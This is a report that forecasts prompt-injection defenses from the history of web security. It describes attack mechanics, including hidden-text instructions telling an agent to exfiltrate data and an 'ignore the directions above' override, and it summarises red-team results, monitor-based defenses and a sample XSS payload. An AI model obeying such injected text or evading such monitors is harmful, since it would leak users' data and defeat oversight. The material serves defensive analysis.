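# How long prompt injection defenses may take, judged by web security history

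## Prompt injection, and how a forecast from web history works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a reply. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The attack became public in 2022, and four years later nobody has a complete remedy. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attack techniques, reports broad agreement in the field that the problem is "not solvable, only containable".

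One way to estimate when good defenses will protect most users is to look at older attacks that a whole industry had to counter. Three web attacks resemble prompt injection in some respects. In cross-site scripting (XSS), a website delivers an attacker's script to a visitor, whose browser runs it with the site's authority. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, using the visitor's login there. Clickjacking places a hidden page over or under a visible one, so a click does something the user did not intend.

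### How the attack works

Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that acts through tools, to summarize a web page about packing for a camping trip. This agent can open web pages, read the user's files and send email. Near the bottom of the page, in white letters on a white background, someone has written that any AI assistant reading the page should first email the user's packing list to a certain address. The agent's software fetches the page and joins its text to the user's request, so the model receives both as one string. The model then outputs a command to email the list, and the software carries it out. The model may still go on to write a good summary, in which case the user notices nothing.

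The weakness comes from that joining step. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described it with an example by Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them.

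A warning of this kind is just more text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and has no separate channel for data. AI companies publish rankings of authority, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's message and a retrieved web page has no authority, and they train models to respect the ranking. This training makes a model more likely to obey the ranking but doesn't put a barrier inside it. Sandoval (2026), in *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today*, recalls that in tests on GPT-3-era models the more capable ones were easier to fool, because an injection exploits the same skill at following instructions that makes a model useful.

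Damianakis and Psounis define the attack precisely enough to separate its two forms. They write the model's input as a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the developer's system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is everything else the software supplies, such as web pages, emails and the output of tools. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to work on. An attacker inserts a text *x*, and the attack succeeds if the response achieves the attacker's objective while breaking the rules in *s* or going against what the user wanted. The injection is direct if *x* is in *u* and indirect if *x* is in *d*, as in the packing-list example. The victim of an indirect injection is usually an innocent user who never sees *x*. Both forms differ from a jailbreak, which aims to get past the model's own safety training and can occur even when there is no developer's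 or user's instruction to override.

Direct injection against a chatbot mostly produces embarrassing text. Indirect injection matters more because of what agents can do. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that invisible text on a web page could steer Bing Chat in the Microsoft Edge sidebar when it read the page. They also pointed out that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. As a rule of thumb for the damage, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

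Some of this has since happened in commercial products. Damianakis and Psounis list working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. That is only about one per 100,000 addresses, but an agent that browses all day reads many pages.

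The security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Goodside, apparently independently, posted his examples on September 11, and Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. Within the week, people on Twitter got a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot to threaten the president. Preamble published its report on September 22. Its researcher Jon Cefalu, in a comment on Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), gave the news coverage and the real-world use of the attack as his reasons for publishing. Preamble has an interest in being first, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), which Selvi wrote for the security firm NCC Group,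 gives the same order of events. Greshake and colleagues published the first paper on indirect injection in February 2023.

### What a browser permits

A browser holds pages from many sites at once, some of them hostile, and tells them apart by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a web address. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match, so the same host reached over http and over https counts as two origins.

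The same-origin policy is the rule that scripts from one origin generally may not read data belonging to another. For example, a script on a gossip site cannot read the webmail open in the next tab. The policy generally does permit sending across origins, so a page on any site can make the browser send a request to any other. Browsers allow this, according to Barth, because blocking such requests would stop people from following links.

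Cookies make the permission to send requests more dangerous. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often as proof that the user has logged in. In the web's original design, the browser attaches a site's cookies to every request for that site, no matter which page caused the request. West and Goodwin (2016) note in the draft standard *first-party-cookies* that an attacker who has never seen a user's cookies can still act with that user's authority by getting the browser to send the request. Security engineers call this kind of authority ambient because the environment supplies it automatically and the request does not have to specify it.

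A web page can display a page from another origin inside a rectangle called a frame, as many sites do with maps and videos. The outer page cannot read the frame's contents, but it can control the frame's position and transparency.

### Two faults in common

Like prompt injection, these attacks exploit a system that treats data as instructions. In *AI Injection Attacks* on the blog text/plain, Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, traces this fault to a basic choice in computer design. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which is convenient but lets an attacker pass off data as program code. Web pages similarly mix ordinary text with scripts. In cross-site scripting, for example, a visitor posts a comment containing a script, the site prints the comment without care, and every later reader's browser runs the script. SQL injection, an attack on databases,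 exploits the same fault.

The other fault is called the confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and its debugging output replaced the billing records.

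Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate which master's authority it was using for a given write. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped for long, because there were other sensitive files and more would come. Hardy preferred to replace names with what he called capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so users can hand over only the access they already have.

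Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay from a web security project, applies the diagnosis to browsers. A browser acts for its user, with the user's logins, and also for whatever site it is displaying. In CSRF, a hostile site makes the browser send a request to a target site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* also describes the browser in CSRF as the user's deputy. In clickjacking, the hostile site loads the target page in a transparent frame on top of something like a game. A user who tries to click on the game clicks a real button on the target page, where they are logged in. Neither attack turns data into code; every component does what its designers specified, but on behalf of the wrong party.

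XSS is less purely an injection problem than its textbook description suggests. The injection gets the script running, but the harm comes from the authority the script then has. Barth uses XSS as his example of ambient authority, because a script injected into a medical site runs with the site's authority and can therefore read the user's records.

Prompt injection also has both faults. The agent treats the words on the camping page as an instruction, then uses its owner's access to files and email to carry it out. By this comparison, XSS is the closest of the three in mechanism, while CSRF and clickjacking share only the second fault.

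Security writers disagree about whether to stress how prompt injection resembles SQL injection or how it differs. Sandoval thinks the comparison "holds up better than most", because trusted and untrusted text share one channel in both. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Databases and browsers process data and instructions differently, and a good defense enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, so David C prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy" and to plan for it to get confused.

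They hardly differ on the facts, but they disagree about where engineers should put their effort, and David C seems to be right about current models. If the first fault can't be repaired, engineers can only reduce the authority an attacker can borrow. Lawrence points out that an agent shut off from the user's data and accounts can do little harm, but it also can't book a restaurant, order flowers and send a calendar reminder.

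### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting estimates how a new case will turn out from how similar past cases turned out. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its use in planning large construction projects. This approach is called taking an outside view, while an inside view builds the estimate from the details of the case at hand. LessWrong's *Inside outside view* gives the example of a worker who gets through a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. If all of that worker's earlier projects were completed just before their deadlines, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside view gives an estimate of about 30 days.

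Kahneman met the problem while helping to write a textbook. The team's own forecast was far too short, and the job took more than seven years. A forecast based on a colleague's knowledge of how long similar teams had taken would have been much closer. In the McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the close match between that forecast and the actual time a fluke. He claimed only that a properly chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies. Facts about the particular case then move the estimate. For example, to guess a woman's height, one starts from the average for women in her city and raises the guess on learning that her son plays center for his school basketball team.

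To forecast progress on prompt injection using the inside view, forecasters would list the unsolved research problems and estimate how long each will take. With the outside view, they start from how long the industry took to counter comparable web attacks, then adjust for differences between a browser and a language model, which can change the estimate substantially.

The forecast depends on which past vulnerabilities count as comparable. Conceptually's *Reference class forecasting* calls disputes over this choice "reference class tennis". One person says that a book takes about a year to write, another replies that this one is a cookbook and that cookbooks take five years or more, and no rule settles who is right. The same dispute can arise over prompt injection. Someone who sees it mainly as data treated as instructions will compare it to XSS and SQL injection, while someone who sees it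 as a confused deputy problem will compare it to CSRF and clickjacking. Greshake and colleagues also place it among attacks on machine-learning models, which have their own history.

The class of three web attacks is also very small, so it can give a range of outcomes but hardly a probability for each. And because engineers found a workable defense against all three, forecasters cannot use it to estimate the chance that a new attack will never have one.

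### Five milestones

Even once the class of attack is settled, the answer to "how long did it take?" depends on what is being timed. A defense for XSS was public by 2000, and sites are still adopting it in 2026, so people can truthfully say either that the problem had a solution very early or that a quarter of a century was not enough. This report records five dates for each attack to keep these answers separate.

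| Milestone | On the web | For prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Someone describes the attack to people who could act on it | May 2022, Preamble's report to OpenAI |
| Public naming | The attack appears in public under the name that stuck | September 2022, Willison's post |
| Fix described | Someone publishes a defense that stops the attack where developers apply it properly | In dispute |
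| Platform support | Every major browser offers the defense | Every leading AI product offers the defense |
| Wide protection | A defense that works covers most sites or users | A defense that works covers most people who use agents |

Five dates give ten possible intervals, so a forecast means little unless it is clear which two dates it runs between. For prompt injection, it barely matters whether the count starts at the first report or the public naming, because they were only 132 days apart. Starting from the paper on indirect injection makes the interval nine months shorter than starting from the first report.

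The third milestone is awkward to apply here because the fix proposed on the day the attack got its name did not work. Willison's first post suggested letting developers pass instructions and data to the model as separate parameters, as they do with databases. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had a model which accepted separate inputs, and that injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

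A stronger candidate came in 2025, when researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a containment design, a way of building an agent that limits the harm it can do even when the model is fooled. If that counts, prompt injection reached the third milestone about three years after the first report. The milestone has not been reached if it requires a model that reliably ignores injected instructions, and on David C's view it may never be.

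Calling a defense one "that works" also requires a standard. Willison argues in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough, because attackers will keep looking until they find one that gets through. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> possible injections 50 tokens long. In the entries they collected from two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct attempts succeeded, but that is enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

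A defense therefore has to hold against adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to that particular defense. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of test prompts is much weaker evidence. Willison also pointed out that each new version of a model may interpret prompts differently, so developers who rely on a carefully worded prompt have to restart their testing with every upgrade. Web developers never faced this problem in the same form, and it means that a milestone reached with such a defense could later be lost.

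Wide protection can also come long after platform support. A browser maker can offer a defense that site owners must switch on, and most of them may not bother. The equivalent for agents would be a safe mode that every leading product includes but few customers use, perhaps because it blocks the tasks they bought the agent for. The date of wide protection is the one that matters to someone who wants to know when it will be reasonable to let an agent act freely in an inbox.

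## Three views on how long a defense will take

Security specialists mostly agree on how prompt injection works, but their expectations for the coming years differ widely. Some expect no complete fix and want developers to plan for attacks that succeed. Others think defenses will develop slowly, as they did on the web, while companies build isolation into browsers and other platforms. Some people at AI companies are more confident, because a company can retrain its model and update it for all customers at once. These views overlap, and OpenAI has published statements that support both the most pessimistic and the most optimistic of them.

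### No complete fix, only less damage

In a post, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly fixed the way SQL injection has been, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came after a decade of break-ins and data leaks, and the attack is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications. The post gives no date for that wave. If it took as long to arrive as the peak in SQL injection did, it would come in the mid-2030s, though agents may well spread faster than database-backed websites did.

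David C expects some attacks to get through, and therefore advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Under one such rule, a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an agent would lose its powerful tools while reading email from strangers. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but filters for known bad phrases help little because an attacker can always reword. Companies should also log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may expose them. David C also advises being suspicious of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong technology for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

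OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expects to work on it for years. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. This view is less bleak than it sounds. Nobody has ended fraud either, but people still bank online because banks have ways to limit the losses.

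Ariel Fogel is a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. Fogel told a London audience in June 2026 that prompt injection remains an unsolved architectural problem, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). He wants companies to constrain what an injected agent can do, with monitoring and automatic shutoffs that work as fast as the agent. But he warned that familiar limits can fail. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's job easier. Willison describes a case from March 2026 in which Snowflake's Cortex agent treated a common file-reading command as safe to run without approval. An injection hid a download of malicious code inside that command, and the agent ran it.

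Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the architectural argument, quoted in Willison (2025): "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." They think each proposed remedy gives attackers something new to exploit. For example, attackers can include in their own text the markers that developers put around untrusted text, or claim a high rank if the model ranks its sources by authority.

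None of this proves that a fix is impossible for every kind of AI system. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible "in the general case". A reader replied that the paper cited for this was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. David C's argument is about current models, and Fogel's advice holds only until models and the software around them can enforce firm separations of privilege. So their forecast is strongest while products use today's kind of language model, and neither of them estimates how long that will be.

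### The web's course again

The security firm Trail of Bits wrote in January 2026, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, that with agents in browsers "we're essentially starting the security journey over again". Its researchers broke into several of these browsers and found a web counterpart for most of their attacks. Text planted in an online document made an agent tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, much as a cross-site script changes what a page displays. Another injection made the agent fetch personal data from a site where the user was logged in and pass it to the attacker. That attack resembles CSRF because the agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies. A hostile direct message on Instagram worked like a script stored in a comment, taking effect when an agent read it.

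Trail of Bits blames the model's inability to tell instructions from data, which engineers don't know how to fix, but it also blames inadequate isolation, which they can improve. It calls the problems "not insurmountable" and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, so that what an agent has read limits where it can send requests. That extension needs further research, but some of the company's other recommendations could go into products quickly.

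But Trail of Bits overstates what the same-origin policy achieved. XSS and CSRF both got past it, and sites and browsers needed further defenses. If agent security develops as web security did, a boundary between origins would be an early step.

In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) of Berkeley make a similar case with a working prototype, also called Prismata. They call the new attack "cross-site prompting". For example, a review on a legitimate shopping site can hijack a customer's agent. They argue that defenses designed for XSS don't work against this attack because it consists of ordinary language, which a filter can't recognize as code. The older principle of giving a program only the powers its task requires still applies, in their view. Prismata follows it by hiding parts of each page from the agent and disabling buttons that the task doesn't need. In their main tests, the average attack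 success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the agent's success rate at ordinary tasks fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%.

Prismata's most important feature for a forecast may be that it requires no work from website owners. Earlier defenses with such fine control over a page required developers to map each site by hand, which would have repeated the slowest part of the web's history. But Prismata assumes that sites already have good protection against ordinary XSS, so it depends partly on progress there. It is also a research system tested on simulated websites, and the agent used in those tests failed most of its tasks even without an attack.

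Some isolation has already reached products. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests so that an injected model has fewer ways to leak data. Willison liked the design because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgment. But this is platform support from only one company, and it doesn't protect users widely because they have to choose it. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

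Nobody who holds this view has given a number of years. Trail of Bits writes only that the web security community "spent years" on its defenses. It also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. The companies that make these browsers are slow to ship even finished fixes that are free to adopt.

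### Faster than the web

The argument for a shorter wait is that fewer parties have to act. Many web defenses required changes by browser makers and then by the owners of millions of sites. A leading AI model runs mostly on its maker's servers, so the maker can replace it for every customer without asking them to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this kind of updating in their security posts, but they don't compare it with the web or forecast a date.

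OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises the draft using the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave the improved model to all Atlas users. The company hopes to find attacks before criminals do, and it can feed attacks it sees in real use into the same process. In October 2025, Stuckey had already described systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025).

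Anthropic has gone furthest in acting on such confidence. Claude Code, its programming agent, used to ask the user to approve many actions one by one. In March 2026 the company introduced an optional auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would use auto mode by default from August 14. In October the company said that most Claude apps would follow within about a week.

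Unlike many security measures, auto mode also saves people effort. Users had been approving 97% of requests, apparently often without reading them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, human review stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the August article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside.

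The models have improved too. In benchmark results that Schneier quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, which came about two months later, in 2.0%. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails trying to get an assistant running the older Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison thinks the companies' training is making attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

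Anthropic's most striking result is harder to interpret. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. If the 72 scenarios were a fair sample of possible attacks, the result would still allow, at the usual 95% confidence level, that up to about 4% of such scenarios could work. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older model instead of adapting them to auto mode. With auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so there was little for auto mode to stop. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

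Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that he said got past auto mode in 80% of runs. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense.

A central update also can't deliver a defense that nobody has found. When Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that Claude's web-fetching tool could leak a user's name and employer, Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links inside the pages it fetched. Microsoft faced a harder problem when Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions could copy themselves from one Word document to the next through Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Willison writes that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but by late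 July there was still none for the whole class of attack.

Progress at one company doesn't protect another company's customers, either. On the benchmark where Opus 5 did well, attacks on the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor.

### Published forecasts

Very few people have put a date or a probability on a defense. The closest thing to a direct forecast is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, called *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* and "prompt injection" attacks. It comes from a list of about 30 forecasting questions that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published in November 2024, according to *You should forecast the future of AI*. An open-weight system is one whose trained model anyone can download, and SOTA stands for "state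 of the art". In September 2025, the market gave these chances that such a system would exist:

| By January 1 of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

To count, the system must have been available for a while, people must generally agree that it is hard to break, and there must be no research paper showing how to break it. It doesn't have to be perfect. The rules list Linux, Chrome and Word as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks.

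These figures imply that a robust system is slightly more likely than not within five years of Preamble's 2022 report, but they deserve little weight. The market had attracted only 116 units of play money, so one or two people could have set the odds, and the odds predate all the results from 2026. The question is stricter than a forecast about prompt injection alone, because the system must also resist jailbreaks. But a single robust system would satisfy it even if hardly anyone used that system, so the odds don't measure the chance of wide protection.

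An early sign of success can mislead an expert. In June 2024 the researcher known as Davidad, a program director at a British government research agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of that year, partly because of a promising new paper. Pressman (2024) set up a busier market on this prediction, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*. It would resolve yes if three experts whom Pressman judged to be of similar standing to Davidad publicly stated that a solution in principle existed. By December traders put the chance at 4%.

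Other forecasts concern the damage from prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year, meaning a catastrophe after a long run of luck has made people careless. He admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months and had been wrong each time. He also predicted that the industry would solve sandboxing, the practice of running code where it can't reach anything valuable, in 2026. He thought the technology existed and mainly had to become easier to use, which fits the view that the web's course will repeat. He didn't give a probability or precise rules for judging either prediction.

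At a machine-learning conference in 2025, Matthew Jagielski asked roughly two dozen researchers what they expected the worst outcome of prompt injection to be that year. Most answers involved malicious code or stolen data. Yiming Zhang guessed that total damages would stay below $10 million. Only one person mentioned defenses. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) interpreted the others' silence as an implicit forecast that no bulletproof defense would arrive that year. The nearest question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2025) was even less specific. It asked whether generative AI would help cause a large-scale cyberattack before 2026, and the three forecasters who answered put the chance at 19%.

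### Where the views part

With so few forecasts, the choice between the three views depends on narrower questions, such as how long known fixes took to spread on the web, and why. A delay that came from millions of site owners each having to do some work may be a poor guide to a handful of AI companies, but one that came from defenses breaking things people relied on will probably recur. Trail of Bits concedes that cutting an agent off from the user's accounts removes much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive.

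People also disagree about whether a fix exists yet. *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, compares today's agents to an operating system in which any program could change any file. Engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, but Microsoft didn't move most of its users to one until the 2000s. For AI, the article argues, nobody knows of a secure design even in principle, and the techniques proposed so far either restrict agents severely or only make attacks harder. On this view, the slow process of getting a fix adopted hasn't begun, though someone who accepts the containment designs of 2025 as a fix would say it has.

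How long a defense takes also depends on who must deploy it and what they would gain. Pressman doubted that AI companies would promptly deploy even a real solution to jailbreaks, because jailbreaks did little harm at the time and users resent overzealous restrictions. Auto mode spread quickly partly because it removed interruptions. Companies would have much less incentive to deploy a defense that blocks useful work. They also can't push an update to people who have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

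The last disagreement is over whether limiting an agent's powers is enough. Fogel calls it a helpful rule of thumb to allow an agent only two of the three elements in Willison's trifecta, but says researchers have shown attacks that work with two. Prismata doesn't try to stop a fake review from influencing which product an agent buys, because reading reviews is part of the task. OpenAI wants people to trust an agent with their browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and such an agent would need a good deal of access to be useful.

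## Cross-site scripting: a fix known in 2000 and still spreading

Cross-site scripting (XSS) had a correct published fix by February 2000, weeks after Microsoft began studying it. More than 26 years later, it still tops the main ranking of software weaknesses, and browser makers are still adding defenses. The delay came partly from leaving each site's developers to apply the fix, and partly from forms of the attack that the first fix didn't handle well.

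### The attack and the fix

Suppose a site's search page repeats the visitor's search term above the results. For a search for tents, the server sends this line of HTML, the language of web pages:

```html
<p>You searched for: tents</p>
```

An attacker sends the victim a link to the same page, with a script where the search term should be. When the victim clicks, the server pastes the script into the page:

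```html
<p>You searched for: <script>sendToAttacker(document.cookie)</script></p>
```

Here `sendToAttacker` stands for a few lines of the attacker's code. The browser can't detect that the script came from the link, so it runs the script with the site's authority. The script sends the attacker the victim's login cookie. Security engineers call this reflected XSS because the site sends the attacker's text back to the visitor. When the site stores the text, as with a script posted in a comment, the attack is stored XSS.

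The fix is output encoding. Before the server puts outside text into a page, it replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code for displaying that character:

```html
<p>You searched for: &lt;script&gt;sendToAttacker(document.cookie)&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

If a site replaces each `<` in user input with `&lt;`, the visitor sees the attacker's code as ordinary text. This works whatever the attacker writes, because in HTML `&lt;` always means a "less than" sign and never the start of a tag. Language models have no equivalent way to mark text so that it is never treated as an instruction.

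The right encoding depends on where the text goes. An attacker can break out of a quoted attribute, such as an image's description, with a quotation mark, so the site has to encode quotation marks too. A link address that begins with `javascript:` can run as code without any angle brackets. A large site inserts outside text in thousands of places, and an attacker needs only one where a developer made a mistake.

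### Old attacks and a new name

Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) dates the company's research to mid-December 1999. On January 16, 2000, a few Microsoft security engineers discussed names, including "Fraudulent Scripting" and "URL Parameter Script Insertion", and by the next day they had agreed on "Cross Site Scripting". The CERT Coordination Center (2000), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that warned the public about security flaws, made the name public on February 2 in an advisory published jointly with several US government security teams.

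The advisory described both forms of the attack. It told developers to encode or filter outside text as they generated each page, to allow only characters they had explicitly approved, and to declare which character set the page used. Users could turn off scripting, which would break many sites, or avoid what the advisory called "promiscuous browsing". Neither was a complete solution, and the advisory concluded that developers would have to change their pages. The center hadn't yet received any reports of attackers using the flaw.

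Some experts objected that the flaw wasn't new. In *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Hollebeek (2000) wrote that experts and hackers had long known about such attacks. He cited attacks on Microsoft's Hotmail and one on eBay called "eBayla". Marc Slemko, who was credited in the advisory for his help, disagreed the next day. He argued that those older attacks were all of the stored kind, which sites had largely dealt with, and that hardly anyone had recognized the reflected kind, which exposed far more sites (Slemko, 2000). He estimated that an attacker could steal accounts on at least half of the ten biggest websites.

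Both were right, but the choice between them changes the date of the first milestone. December 1999 seems the better date, because the research done then led directly to the name and the advisory. But it makes the industry look somewhat faster than it was, since stored XSS had already existed for an unknown time.

Slemko also saw why the fix would spread slowly. He had spoken to people at a couple of leading e-commerce sites who had read the advisory but didn't think it applied to them, even though their sites were completely vulnerable. He warned that correct encoding was much harder than some guides suggested, especially for sites that wanted to let harmless HTML through. For example, if a page didn't declare its character set, a browser might read `+ADwK-` as a "less than" sign, and the site's encoding would miss it. He also listed seven web server programs that were vulnerable as installed,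 so a site could fix all its own code and still be exposed.

### Protecting the cookie

The first defense built into a browser dealt only with cookie theft. Microsoft's *No Cookies for You!* (2002) announced it that October for Internet Explorer 6. When a site adds the word HttpOnly to a cookie, the browser still sends the cookie to the site but hides it from scripts. In the search example, the attacker's script would get an empty string instead of the cookie.

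Howard (2002) of Microsoft explained in *A technique to mitigate cookie-stealing XSS attacks* that HttpOnly doesn't fix XSS, and compared the feature to a very small insurance policy. Jeremiah Grossman of the web security company WhiteHat agreed, pointing out that it only stops scripts from reading the cookie.

Even this small change spread slowly. Firefox didn't support HttpOnly until July 2007 (Freitag, 2007, *Firefox Now Supports HttpOnly Cookies*), nearly five years after Internet Explorer. HttpOnly is now common. When the security researcher Scott Helme crawled the million most popular websites in June 2026, 819,002 responded, and 71% of those that set a cookie used HttpOnly (Helme, 2026).

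In October 2005 the Samy worm showed how much a script can do without stealing a cookie. As Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* reported, a 19-year-old put code in his profile on MySpace, a social network with 32 million members. When another member viewed the profile, the code added "Samy" to that member's friends, wrote "... and Samy is my hero" on the member's own profile, and copied itself there, so it spread to that profile's visitors too. *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), a WhiteHat paper, calls Samy the first major XSS worm and says it altered more than a million profiles overnight. HttpOnly wouldn't have stopped it, because the code ran in each victim's logged-in session.

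MySpace had tried to remove scripts from profiles. It couldn't encode everything, because members decorated their profiles with HTML, so it had to filter out scripts while leaving other HTML intact, which Slemko had called extremely difficult. Simon Willison (2005), in *14th October 2005*, linked to a technical explanation of the worm and called it a fascinating account of the holes in MySpace's filtering.

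There is little evidence that the worm changed anyone's priorities, although the timing fits. Firefox added HttpOnly 21 months after the worm, Microsoft introduced a browser filter in 2008, and work on Content Security Policy began in 2009. But Microsoft had other reasons to act, and the growing number of bugs may have mattered as much as the worm. Microsoft's *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter* described XSS as having reached "epidemic proportions" and cited a count by the security company Symantec of 11,253 XSS vulnerabilities on particular websites in the second half of 2007, up 62% from the first half.

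### Filters in the browser

The 2008 filter, in Internet Explorer 8, was on by default and required nothing from website owners. Eric Lawrence, who had worked on that browser, tells the filter's history in text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018). When a link led from one site to another, the filter searched the request for text that could be a script, then checked whether the same text came back in the page. If it did, the filter disabled the script. Chrome added a similar feature, XSS Auditor, in 2010. It ran later, after the browser had worked out the page's structure, which made it faster and more accurate.

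Microsoft said its filter "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea", as Helme quotes in *Edge to remove XSS Auditor*. By Lawrence's count, a filter of this type can help with only one of four classes of XSS. An attacker could also test attacks against the filter in private and release only those that got through. Chrome then needed about six weeks to ship a fix to its users, and Internet Explorer needed at least a few months. Making the filter stricter would have broken more harmless pages.

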